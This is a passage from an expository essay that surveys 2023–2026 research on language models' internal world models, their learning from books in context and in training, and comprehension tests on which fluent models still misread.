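
h ← h − α ∂L/∂h

L is the probe's loss when its target is the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of each step. Repeating the step moves h until the probe reads, for example, a black disc where there was a white one. The researchers had to repeat the edit at later layers, because the network partly restored the old colour from information it had computed earlier. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board. The network averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both legal moves it left out and illegal ones it included. For boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have seen those boards, so it must have been applying something like the rule to the board it had stored.

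*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network stores each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player who moves next, rather than as black or white. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The network stores the product m = c × t. To recover the colour from m, a probe has to multiply by t again, and no linear function can multiply two of its inputs. A linear probe works when the labels are changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", and adding a vector to the activations is enough to control the network's moves.

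Probes can miss information that a model represents in a simple form. In this case, the researchers missed it because they had looked for the concept that a human observer would use.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test on seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they all come to represent the layout of the board in similar ways. So the result doesn't depend on one small network. But an Othello transcript is unusual as a text because it determines the board completely, every move means the same thing wherever it occurs, and a reader needs no knowledge of everyday objects to follow it.

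### Places and dates

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for knowledge of the actual world in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Meta's open Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. For the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. Probes also recovered roughly when historical figures had died and when news headlines had appeared. The probes were more accurate on larger models.

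Gurnee and Tegmark's probe did badly within New York City, and it placed a country's cities less accurately when they left that country out of its training. Some of the map's precision had therefore come from the probe, which had learned where on the globe each region belongs.

This is a different kind of world model from the beakers. It resembles an atlas because it holds what is always true of a place rather than what has just happened in a story. Such facts are part of the general knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could supply. Their presence in the network doesn't mean that the network uses them to work out a route.

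### Streets that don't exist

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn, and a probe of their activations could usually identify which intersection a route had reached. By the standards of the Othello work, the networks seemed to have learned a map of the city.

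The researchers then used a requirement from the theory of automata, the mathematics of systems that move between states. Suppose two routes x and y lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Any sequence of turns z that is legal after x must then be legal after y:

state(x) = state(y) ⇒ for every z, legal(xz) ⇔ legal(yz)

The networks often wrongly treated the same intersection differently depending on how the route had reached it. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran over others at impossible angles. Because of these flaws, closing only 1% of streets cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

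Variety in the training data mattered. A network trained on random walks through the city did better than one trained on the shortest routes, though it was still incoherent. In Othello, the network trained on random games passed the researchers' tests, while the one trained on championship games did not, although it made legal moves most of the time. Championship games and shortest routes cover a narrow range of situations. Written text also describes some situations far more often than others, so a language model trained on it may be more like the network trained on championship games than the one trained on random games.

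Vafa and colleagues' 2025 paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict planets' orbits would draw on Newton's law of gravitation in a new task. The researchers trained it on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their orbits almost perfectly, then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet at each moment. The forces it predicted fitted strange formulas rather than Newton's law, and the formulas changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Commercial language models from 2025 did no better when the researchers put the orbits and some of the forces into the prompt, although all of them can state Newton's law.

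The network trained only on orbits could predict where a planet would be next without learning about forces, so its failure to learn them is less serious than it sounds. Astronomers predicted planetary positions well for centuries before Newton, and the training rewarded the network only for prediction. This also weakens Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires a model of what produced the data. A network needs only a model good enough for its predictions, and the simplest such model may be a collection of local rules.

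### Improbable, impossible and nonsensical

Understanding ordinary text also requires a sense of what can happen, which Melanie Mitchell thought machines lacked. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (ICLR 2026), Michael Lepori, Jennifer Hu, Thomas Serre, Ellie Pavlick and colleagues looked for this sense in language models. They sorted sentences by whether the event described was ordinary, improbable, impossible or nonsensical. To take an invented example, a man might keep his money in a wallet (ordinary), a teapot (improbable), a flame (impossible) or last Tuesday (nonsensical).

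Earlier studies compared the probabilities that models give to sentences about improbable and impossible events, and found that models sometimes rate an impossible event as more likely than an improbable one. But these probabilities also depend on other things, such as how common the words are. Lepori and colleagues instead subtracted the average activations for one category of sentence from the average for another. The resulting vector points from the first category to the second, and a new sentence's position along it indicates which category the sentence belongs to.

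These vectors separated the categories more reliably than the probabilities had. They appeared in a consistent order as models trained for longer or grew larger. The positions of the sentences also helped predict how people would classify them, including where people disagreed. So models can represent what is possible more accurately than their word probabilities suggest. The models studied were open and much smaller than the commercial models of 2026. The evidence is also mostly about what the activations contain rather than how a model uses them when it reads a story.

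### Who brought whom to whom

Knowing which events are possible isn't always enough to tell who did what in a sentence. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (*When word order matters*, eLife, 2025, revised 2026) compared models with human brains on sentences that use the same words in different roles, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read 108 such sentences in a brain scanner, and about 500 others rated online how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning.

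For every pair, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were, and how similar the two representations in each model were. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. Over all 5,778 pairs, a model could do reasonably well from vocabulary alone. The interesting pairs were the 918 that shared most of their words:

| What represented the sentences | Correlation with the brain | Correlation with people's ratings |
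|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of concepts and their relations | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role, such as agent or recipient | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The transformers tended to treat the swapped sentences as too similar. The researchers found that nearly all the transformers they tested correlated negatively with the brain data, and concluded that transformers don't combine grammar and word meaning into a representation like the brain's.

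This finding is narrower than it looks. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, lists the five transformers as ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's embeddings. None of these is a chatbot, and most date from 2019 to 2022. The comparison also reduces each sentence to a single vector, whereas in the beaker experiment, the information was spread over separate words. When Fodor and colleagues compared the layers of Llama 3, a model from 2024, two early layers correlated slightly positively and the later ones negatively.

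People's own ratings of these sentence pairs had almost no correlation with brain activity, so a poor match with the brain doesn't mean that a model gets the meaning wrong. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.838, higher than any model in the table. They also used GPT-4 to label the role of each word for the model that best matched brain activity. Fodor and colleagues stress that their results don't show that transformers fail to represent roles.

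### A spider nobody mentioned

In July 2026 Gurnee, by then at the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which studied commercial models directly. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the autumn of 2025. Its method doesn't require researchers to decide beforehand which fact to look for. For each layer ℓ they calculated how a small change in the activations there would affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

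J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix the model uses to turn its final vectors into words, to give a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the parts of the activations that stood for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 two-step questions like this, a swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

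To check whether the vector for "spider" already contained a little of "8", the researchers compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to have found the animal first and then the number of legs. In the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

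The same stored concept could also serve different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" in the activations changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to fit China. This is close to Russell's goal of turning language into structures that reasoning can operate on, and no one designed the model to work this way. But the swaps were unreliable. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

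In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When they asked for a well-known author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Information about the passage's language must therefore reach the output by more than one route, and only some tasks use the route that the lens finds. Casto and colleagues proposed a similar division in people, whose language regions can manage a shallow reading without passing much information to the rest of the brain.

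A list of words contains less information than a situation model. The standard form of the lens finds concepts that have a one-word name, and it would list "Elsie", "aunt" and "call" whichever of the two women had picked up the phone. The work also comes from the company that makes the models, and outsiders can't repeat it on Claude because they can't examine its internals, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

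Prakash and colleagues tested something closer to the wallet story in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In their short stories, two characters each change the state of an object, and one may not know what the other did. The researchers swapped activations between stories and found that the model links each character to an object and its state by the order in which the text mentions them, then looks up the combination when a question requires it. The stories follow a fixed pattern, but the information the model keeps about them includes what each character believes.

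### The kind of model the evidence supports

The studies tested very different things, and those that could check their findings against the most complete sets of known answers used the smallest or most artificial networks.

| Study | Networks | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Nye and Andreas | BART and T5, from 2019, trained further on the task | Probe and edit |
| Li, Hopkins and colleagues | Small GPT trained only on Othello | Probe and edit |
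| Gurnee and Tegmark | Llama 2, from 2023 | Mainly probes |
| Vafa and colleagues | Transformers trained only on routes, games or orbits, plus some commercial models | Tests of coherence |
| Lepori and colleagues | Open language models of several sizes | Directions in the activations |
| Fodor and colleagues | Sentence encoders, mostly from 2019 to 2022, and Llama 3 | Comparison with brains and ratings |
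| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude models from late 2025 | Lens and edit |

Together, these findings support the view that some networks use a partial and local world model. It is partial because a network may record one beaker correctly and still get the full set wrong, or represent where countries are but not streets. It is local because a network can predict very well along familiar routes even though the separate pieces of its map don't fit together. Editing the internal records of beakers, boards and spiders showed that such records can determine what a network does next. Bender and Koller and their critics disagree about whether this gives the network's words meaning. The edits can't settle that dispute, though Rhee counts such findings as indirect evidence of a borrowed kind of reference.

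Researchers trained these networks to predict, and the networks learned to track beakers, boards and characters' beliefs without anyone designing a format for it. This is the important fact for premise 4, because it counts against the strong version of Marcus and Davis's claim, that networks which learn statistics can't build internal models of such things at all. It doesn't rule out the weaker version, that the models are too patchy to rely on. The street map is the best evidence for the weaker version, but it comes from a network trained only on directions. A language model trained on most of the web has far more ways to learn that two routes lead to the same corner.

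## What models can learn from a book, 2023 to 2026

Marcus and Davis wanted machines that could read, partly because no doctor can keep up with the medical journals. A language model that can reproduce only facts repeated many times on the web wouldn't help a doctor with a paper published this morning. So the practical question behind premise 1 is whether a model can take in a book or article that is new to it and use the contents.

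A model can take in a book through its input or through training. Suppose the book contains the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", about a person and a film that don't exist, and someone asks the model who directed the film.

With in-context learning, the book is part of the input:

1. A program splits the book into tokens and puts them in front of the question.
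2. At each layer, the network computes a key and a value for every token of the book.
3. The tokens of the question produce queries. If these match the keys from the sentence about Barrington, attention passes on information from that sentence.
4. The model writes "Daphne Barrington". Its parameters haven't changed, so once someone clears the input, it no longer has the book.

With in-weights learning, the book is training text:

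1. The model predicts each token of the book from the tokens before it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, as in pretraining.
2. The program goes through the whole book this way, perhaps several times.
3. Someone asks the question without supplying the book, and the answer has to come from the parameters.

GPT-2 could process 1,024 tokens at a time, about two pages. By 2024 some of Google's Gemini models accepted a million, about eight novels of ordinary length, and researchers could start testing models on whole books.

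### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, has virtually no presence on the web, according to *Cartridges* (2025), so a model is unlikely to have learned it in pretraining. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it for a test called Machine Translation from One Book. The model gets a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences, and then has to translate new sentences. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

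*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) found problems with that comparison. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the person may have kept learning from them. Google had also asked this person, who wasn't fluent, to rate both the model's translations and their own.

Aycock and colleagues mainly wanted to know which part of the book helped the model translate. A grammar of this kind contains example sentences with translations, which make up less than a fifth of the text, and long explanations of how the language works. They separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, the cheaper of Google's two models. They scored translations from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

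| What the model had in its input | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples and word pairs from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The book's explanations helped a model that was given nothing else, but a word list one ninth as long helped more. With the whole book, the model scored 3.6 points higher than with the examples alone when translating into Kalamang, and 0.3 points lower when translating into English. Aycock and colleagues attributed the gain to vocabulary, because scores across all their experiments closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the input. They found much the same with Nepali and Guarani, which were already in the model's pretraining data.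 Giving the model the whole Guarani grammar lowered its score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2.

They also trained a small translation model on only the example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics chip. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, matching Gemini with the whole book, but did worse when translating into English.

This is discouraging for Russell's chemistry test, because a textbook teaches largely by explanation. But a reference grammar describes a language for linguists rather than teaching people to speak it. Aycock and colleagues also didn't run the same comparison on people, who might learn less from the explanations than one would expect. The model could use grammar for some purposes. When it had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words out of order, it did best with the book's examples plus a list of the language's grammatical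 features, such as its word order. Aycock and colleagues say their results don't show that language models can't understand books in general.

### Whole novels

Understanding a novel requires following people and events over hundreds of pages. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues asked people who had recently read a novel to write pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differ in a single respect. The test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs on 67 books. All but four came out in 2023 or 2024, to make it unlikely that they were in a model's pretraining data.

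One pair of claims on NoCha's website is about Nusis, a character in the novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that she can't work out what type of portal a certain "reagents key" opens, and the false one is that she can. She can't because the supposed key is the cure for a poison.

A model is given the whole book and one claim at a time. The claims come in pairs, one true and one false, and the model gets credit only if it labels both correctly, so guessing earns 25%. GPT-4o did best, with 55.8% of pairs correct. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 48.1%. None of the openly available models did better than guessing.

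Karpinska and colleagues put human accuracy on single claims at 97.4%, because second readers agreed with 148 of 152 labels. GPT-4o got about 77% of single claims right. If the readers' mistakes were independent, they would get both claims in a pair right about 95% of the time (0.974²).

Three of the researchers also checked the explanations for books they had read, and found that 15 of GPT-4o's 69 correct labels came with an incorrect explanation. In one of them, GPT-4o quoted a sentence about one character grabbing another by the neck, but that sentence isn't in the book.

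The models' mistakes had a pattern:

- On average, the commercial models got 59.8% of pairs right when one or two sentences settled the matter, and 41.6% when the reader needed the whole book.
- They got 56.4% on historical novels, 46.8% on contemporary ones and 38.8% on fantasy and other speculative fiction. The models may have been filling gaps with knowledge of the real world, which is less use in an invented one.
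- On collections of short stories, most models did worse with the whole collection in the input than with only the story in question. Claude 3 Opus lost as much as 44.5 points.
- When a simple search program picked out 50 excerpts, on average 17% of the book, GPT-4o still got 49.7%. So a good part of its score didn't depend on following the story from beginning to end.

Yu, Chung and colleagues wrote a year later in *PRELUDE* (2025) that models had largely solved the public part of NoCha, which consists of classic novels that are out of copyright. But models have almost certainly been trained on those novels and on many summaries of them. Karpinska and colleagues keep the claims about new books private so that nobody can train models on them.

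Prior exposure was a large problem for anyone building such a test. For *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11,584 questions about 103 novels, using Wikipedia's plot summaries as a guide. They asked four leading models to answer without the book and threw out every question that any of them got right. This filter, along with checks for errors and oddly obscure questions, left 1,124. Even on these, a model without the book could score up to 11.7%.

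GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models all scored above 64.8% on the novels that fit whole in their input. The best system that instead searched the book in several rounds and read only what it found scored 64.8%. Du and colleagues checked a sample of 100 questions and found faults in five, so a perfect reader would probably score about 95%. Most of the twelve models still struggled with long books, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

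Length no longer seems to be much of an obstacle for the best models. On *LongBench Pro* (2026), a set of tasks on long documents in English and Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.50 on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 71.77 on texts of about 256,000. If it had struggled with long texts, the gap should have been much wider. The remaining errors occur at both lengths and have more to do with combining information than with length.

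Newer models do better still when given the right passage. *Narrative World Model* (2026) reports results on 176 questions about long fiction. Given the chapter that contained the answer, Claude Opus 4.8 got all of them right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 175. Opus 4.8 had also adjudicated the benchmark, so its perfect score means little, but Gemini's score is stronger evidence. When an ordinary retrieval program chose the passages, both models answered 17.6% of the questions correctly. A more elaborate program that stored the story as a graph raised this to 89.8% for Opus and 84.1% for Gemini.

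This evidence suggests that a 2026 model can read a chapter it is given about as well as this kind of question can measure. There is less evidence for questions that depend on a whole new novel, and the best scores on those for models up to mid-2025 were well below a careful reader's.

### Why "A is B" doesn't teach "B is A"

A million tokens of input can hold a few books but not a library. The machine that Russell, Marcus and Davis had in mind would retain what it read and combine it with its other knowledge, which requires updating its parameters.

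Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models keep less from their training text than one would expect. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, GPT-4 made up names and descriptions of celebrities, and a program paired them at random so that no pair could have been in the pretraining text. The researchers then trained models further on sentences that always put the name first, such as the one about Daphne Barrington. When they gave the description and asked for the name, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

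The training objective explains much of this. Let A be the name and B the description. On the sentence "A is B", the loss is roughly

−ln p(A) − ln p(B | A)

Training lowers it by making the description more probable after the name. For a person reasoning about the fact, Bayes' rule gives the other direction as well:

p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / p(B)

But in a language model the two sides of this equation are predictions about two different strings of text. No term in the loss links them, and in these experiments the network didn't learn to connect them by itself. A person who reads that Barrington directed the film, by contrast, can usually say who directed it.

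Berglund and colleagues pointed out that the model can do this too if the sentence is in its input. So the failure lies in how training stores the fact, and it doesn't show that the model misunderstands the sentence.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note that the problem persists even after trillions of training tokens. They trace it to Zipf's law, by which a few things come up very often and most come up rarely, so a rarely mentioned fact will often appear in only one order. They propose training on every passage twice, the second time with the word order reversed but names and similar phrases left intact.

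Changing the training objective also helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% and Llama 0%. Changing how Llama was further trained raised its score by about 70 points. These remedies removed most of the problem without a theory of facts or reference. This weakens an argument that someone who holds premise 4 could have made, that the reversal curse shows models lack the ability to represent facts apart from their wording.

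### What it takes to store a book

A model can memorize a text and still fail to answer questions about it, even when the question runs in the same direction as the text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on short biographies of invented people. Models that saw each biography in only one wording could learn to recite it but still mostly fail to answer questions about the person, even after training on questions and answers about other people in the set. Models mostly succeeded when each biography came in several wordings, with the sentences in different orders. The network seems to tie a birthplace to the exact words before it when it sees only one wording, whereas varied wordings force it to tie the birthplace to the person's name, which stays the same.

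Most books state most of their facts once. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, therefore tried to create the variety artificially. They took 265 articles and short books, about 5,000 tokens each and 1.3 million in all, and rewrote them with a method they call EntiGraph:

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a document and lists the people, places and concepts in it.
2. For pairs and triples from the list, it writes a new text about how they are related in the document.
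3. A smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trains on all these texts.
4. The smaller model answers questions about the documents without seeing them.

A document with 30 items on its list has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 triples, so a short article can yield thousands of texts, each approaching its contents from a different angle.

Yang and colleagues made 455 million tokens of training text from 1.3 million tokens of documents. Training on this text improved the model's accuracy by 80% as much as putting the documents in its input would have. Simple paraphrasing did much worse because new paraphrases soon stopped helping. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which revisits Yang and colleagues' method, attributes this to the paraphrases' lack of variety.

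That is 350 training tokens for every token of the original. At this rate, other texts would need:

| Text | Tokens in the original | Training tokens at 350 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average document in the experiment | 5,000 | 1.75 million |
| Average novel in NoCha | 127,000 | 45 million |
| A textbook of 300,000 tokens | 300,000 | 105 million |

Yang and colleagues mention that a 13-year-old has learned everything she knows from fewer than 100 million tokens of language. That is less text than 1,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each.

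The ratio is only a rough guide. It comes from short documents, and the researchers stopped at 455 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of text, so every doubling added about the same number of points, with no threshold where it jumped. The ratio also counts only one reading by the student, but students reread, take notes and do exercises. They also forget a good deal, and they start with knowledge that makes new material easier to remember, like the third-graders who knew soccer. Llama 3 started with far more, having trained on 15 trillion tokens, but it still couldn't learn much from the original documents alone.

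The quality of the new text seems to matter as much as the amount. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) describes a method in which the model chooses its own ways of studying a document, such as quizzing itself, drawing analogies or linking facts to others it knows. On a test of short factual questions, a model recalled 16% of the answers after training on the relevant Wikipedia pages as written, and 66% after training on its own study material from the same pages. A person with the pages open could have found nearly all the answers.

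Models don't reliably remember even famous books. For the PRELUDE test, Yu and colleagues had models invent 795 pieces of backstory for characters in 13 novels. The task is to judge whether each one fits the book. They illustrate a contradiction with an example from another book, *The Chronicles of Narnia*. The backstory has Eustace Scrubb born in London, but the novel puts his birth in Cambridge. On part of the test, people who knew the books well scored 81.7, measured as the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.1 without any text of the books, the best of any model. Giving it 40 excerpts from the book lowered its score to 60.7, while GPT-4o's rose from 57.8 to 62.9. The comparison didn't include a model given the complete novel, so it measures what models retain from pretraining more than how well they read.

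Both rewriting methods depend on a model that can already read. GPT-4 Turbo had to make sense of each article in its input before it could write thousands of texts about it. Pretraining on trillions of tokens seems to give a model enough general knowledge to get past Schubert's bootstrap problem, and after that it can read new documents in context and turn them into its own training material. Learning from an article this way takes a lot of computing, but people don't have to translate the text into logic page by page, as they did in Project Halo.

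### Russell's chemistry textbook in 2026

Russell wanted a machine to read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, without multiple choice and with its derivations shown. The exam part looks much less demanding now than it did in 2018. GPT-4 did well on the Advanced Placement chemistry exam by 2023, and in 2026 ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking outscored the best applicant to the University of Tokyo's most competitive science course. The Tokyo result covers several subjects, not just chemistry, but a model probably couldn't achieve it without being able to write out solutions to difficult scientific problems.

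People more often cite GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Epoch AI, a research group that runs such tests independently, measured 87% for Grok 4 and 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, close to what the two companies had reported themselves. These scores don't answer Russell's question, because GPQA offers four possible answers to each question. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, it will score

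s + (1 − s)/4

so a score of 85% corresponds to knowing 80%. If it can also always rule out two wrong options, for instance because their units or orders of magnitude are impossible, the same score corresponds to knowing only 70%. In an exam with open questions it would have no options to rule out. Nor does a letter from A to D show how a model reached it, and GPT-4o's explanations in NoCha are a reminder that a right answer can come with wrong reasons.

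None of these exams involves a textbook, though, and Russell's test was about learning from one. What the book contributes is the difference between two scores:

gain = score with the book − score without it

A model will gain little from reading a school chemistry book, because its pretraining already covered so much of the subject. If it scores 90% without the book, the book can add at most 10 points.

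A fair version of the exam would need chemistry that wasn't in the model's training data. An examiner could use a research area that began after the model's training ended, or write a textbook for an imaginary world where, say, carbon forms three bonds. The model would take the exam without the book, with the book in its input, and after training on the book. Chemists would mark the derivations as well as the answers.

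Kalamang is the closest test so far to this. The language was new to the models, they scored very low without the book, and they clearly improved with it. But the gain came almost entirely from vocabulary and example sentences. A chemistry student who learned this way would manage problems that resembled the worked examples and get stuck on those that needed a principle stated only in the prose. Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and it's quite possible that a 2026 model would learn more from the explanations.

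Yang and colleagues discuss a case of learning in the weights that is nearly the same as Russell's. They imagine teaching a model a new area of mathematics from a handful of textbooks, and expect that training on the textbooks directly would mostly fail. They think linear algebra is easier for a model to learn because the web also has lecture notes, forum discussions and working programs on it.

I don't think any system has clearly passed Russell's test. Current models can very probably solve the problems, but nobody has shown that they can learn to solve them by reading a book on unfamiliar material. Russell expected a machine to learn to read first and then to read every book ever written. Language models were trained on a large part of what people have written before they could make much use of one new book, and they still learn far less from reading it once than a person does.

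## Tests on which fluent models still misread, 2023 to 2026

By 2026 language models could solve hard exam problems and write out their solutions, but researchers kept finding much easier questions that good models got wrong. Some took these mistakes as evidence that the models had learned to produce language without understanding it. They first had to explain how a system could write so well while understanding so poorly.

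### Getting language right and using it

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) separate two skills in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowing the rules and regularities of a language, such as that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are" although "cabinet" is closer to the verb. *Functional linguistic competence* is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and a sense of what other people think. Mahowald and colleagues count word meanings and how they combine as formal. For the Elsie sentence, formal competence would tell a reader only that "some female person did not answer", and working out that she is the aunt would take functional competence.

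The distinction between language and reasoning comes from the human brain. Some people lose nearly all their language after a stroke but can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. The brain's language regions respond to sentences but not to sums or computer programs. So a system that is good at language may not be good at thinking, and one that reasons badly may still be a good model of language.

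Mahowald and colleagues concluded that language models were close to people in formal competence, at least in English. One model, trained on about as much language as a child might hear, scored 86% on a test of distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, compared with 89% for people. Functional competence was patchy: models could recognize that a sentence like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" was well formed and still have trouble inferring that better syntax would mean better semantics. More training text had improved functional competence less consistently than formal competence, and developers had turned to training on human ratings and connecting models to other programs.

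This is a middle position on premise 4, since predicting words would be enough for form but perhaps not for use. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that two abilities can use different parts of an adult brain without having developed separately. A network also needn't divide the work as a brain does. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) suggests that if these mechanisms aren't separate in models, developers may need new designs or training methods to separate them.

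### Who deceived whom

Dentella, Günther and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, wrote 40 questions about short texts for *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023). To make the texts as easy to read as possible, they used common verbs and names instead of pronouns, and avoided negation. One text was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". The question was whether, in this context, Mary deceived Lucy, and the correct answer is yes.

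The revised paper covers seven models, which the researchers tested in December 2023 and February 2024: ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Llama 2, Bard, Gemini, Falcon and Mixtral. Each model got every question three times with no limit on answer length, and three times with the instruction "Answer using just one word". The researchers also gave each of 400 native English speakers half the questions, again three times.

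ChatGPT-4 got 83% right, Llama 2 and Falcon got 66%, and the seven models together did no better than chance. Based on the coefficients of the researchers' statistical analysis, a typical person has about a 96% chance of answering a typical question correctly. The models have about a 44% chance when replies can be any length and 69% when the prompt asks for one word. Some of the difference between the two settings comes from the scoring, because in the one-word setting the researchers counted only the first relevant part of a reply and ignored any contradictions after it.

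ChatGPT-4 was probably misreading particular questions repeatedly. If it had made random errors in 17% of its replies, its three answers to a question would have matched about 58% of the time (0.83³ + 0.17³), but even the least stable model matched on 66% of questions.

Gemini was given the text "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck" and asked whether anyone had read to Franck. Its answer, which is hard to imagine from a person, was that this was uncertain, partly because it had no information about what John was reading.

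Half of the 40 questions are less clear-cut. "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" doesn't state whether anyone kissed Molly, but the expected answer is "no". Whether missing information means "no" depends on the kind of text. If a timetable lists no train at six, there isn't one, but a diary that mentions no kiss is weak evidence that none happened. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on rules whose conclusions depend on how one reads "not" when information is missing. When the prompt didn't specify a reading, two frontier models defaulted to the same one. A model can lose points without misreading the text if it treats missing information differently from the person who wrote the test.

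### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Teachers often ask for a definition to check whether a student understands a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake.

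They put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept assigns 1 to every valid use and 0 to every invalid one, and f* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* S is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having f*. A model has *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of the story, if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They asked each model to define a concept, since a correct definition would normally suggest that a person understands it. They also asked the models to decide whether an example fits the concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit one so that it does or doesn't fit.

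The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% at editing them. The reported failure rate for judging examples is 0.55, but 1 on that scale means guessing between yes and no, so the models were wrong about 28% of the time. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme when it had to use one, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

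A weakness of the study is that it has no human scores on the same tasks for comparison. It instead presents examples of failures as ones that no one who understood the concept would make. Many are convincing, but plenty of students can recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and then miss it in a story. Some of the stories came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and even experts might disagree about which bias a post displays.

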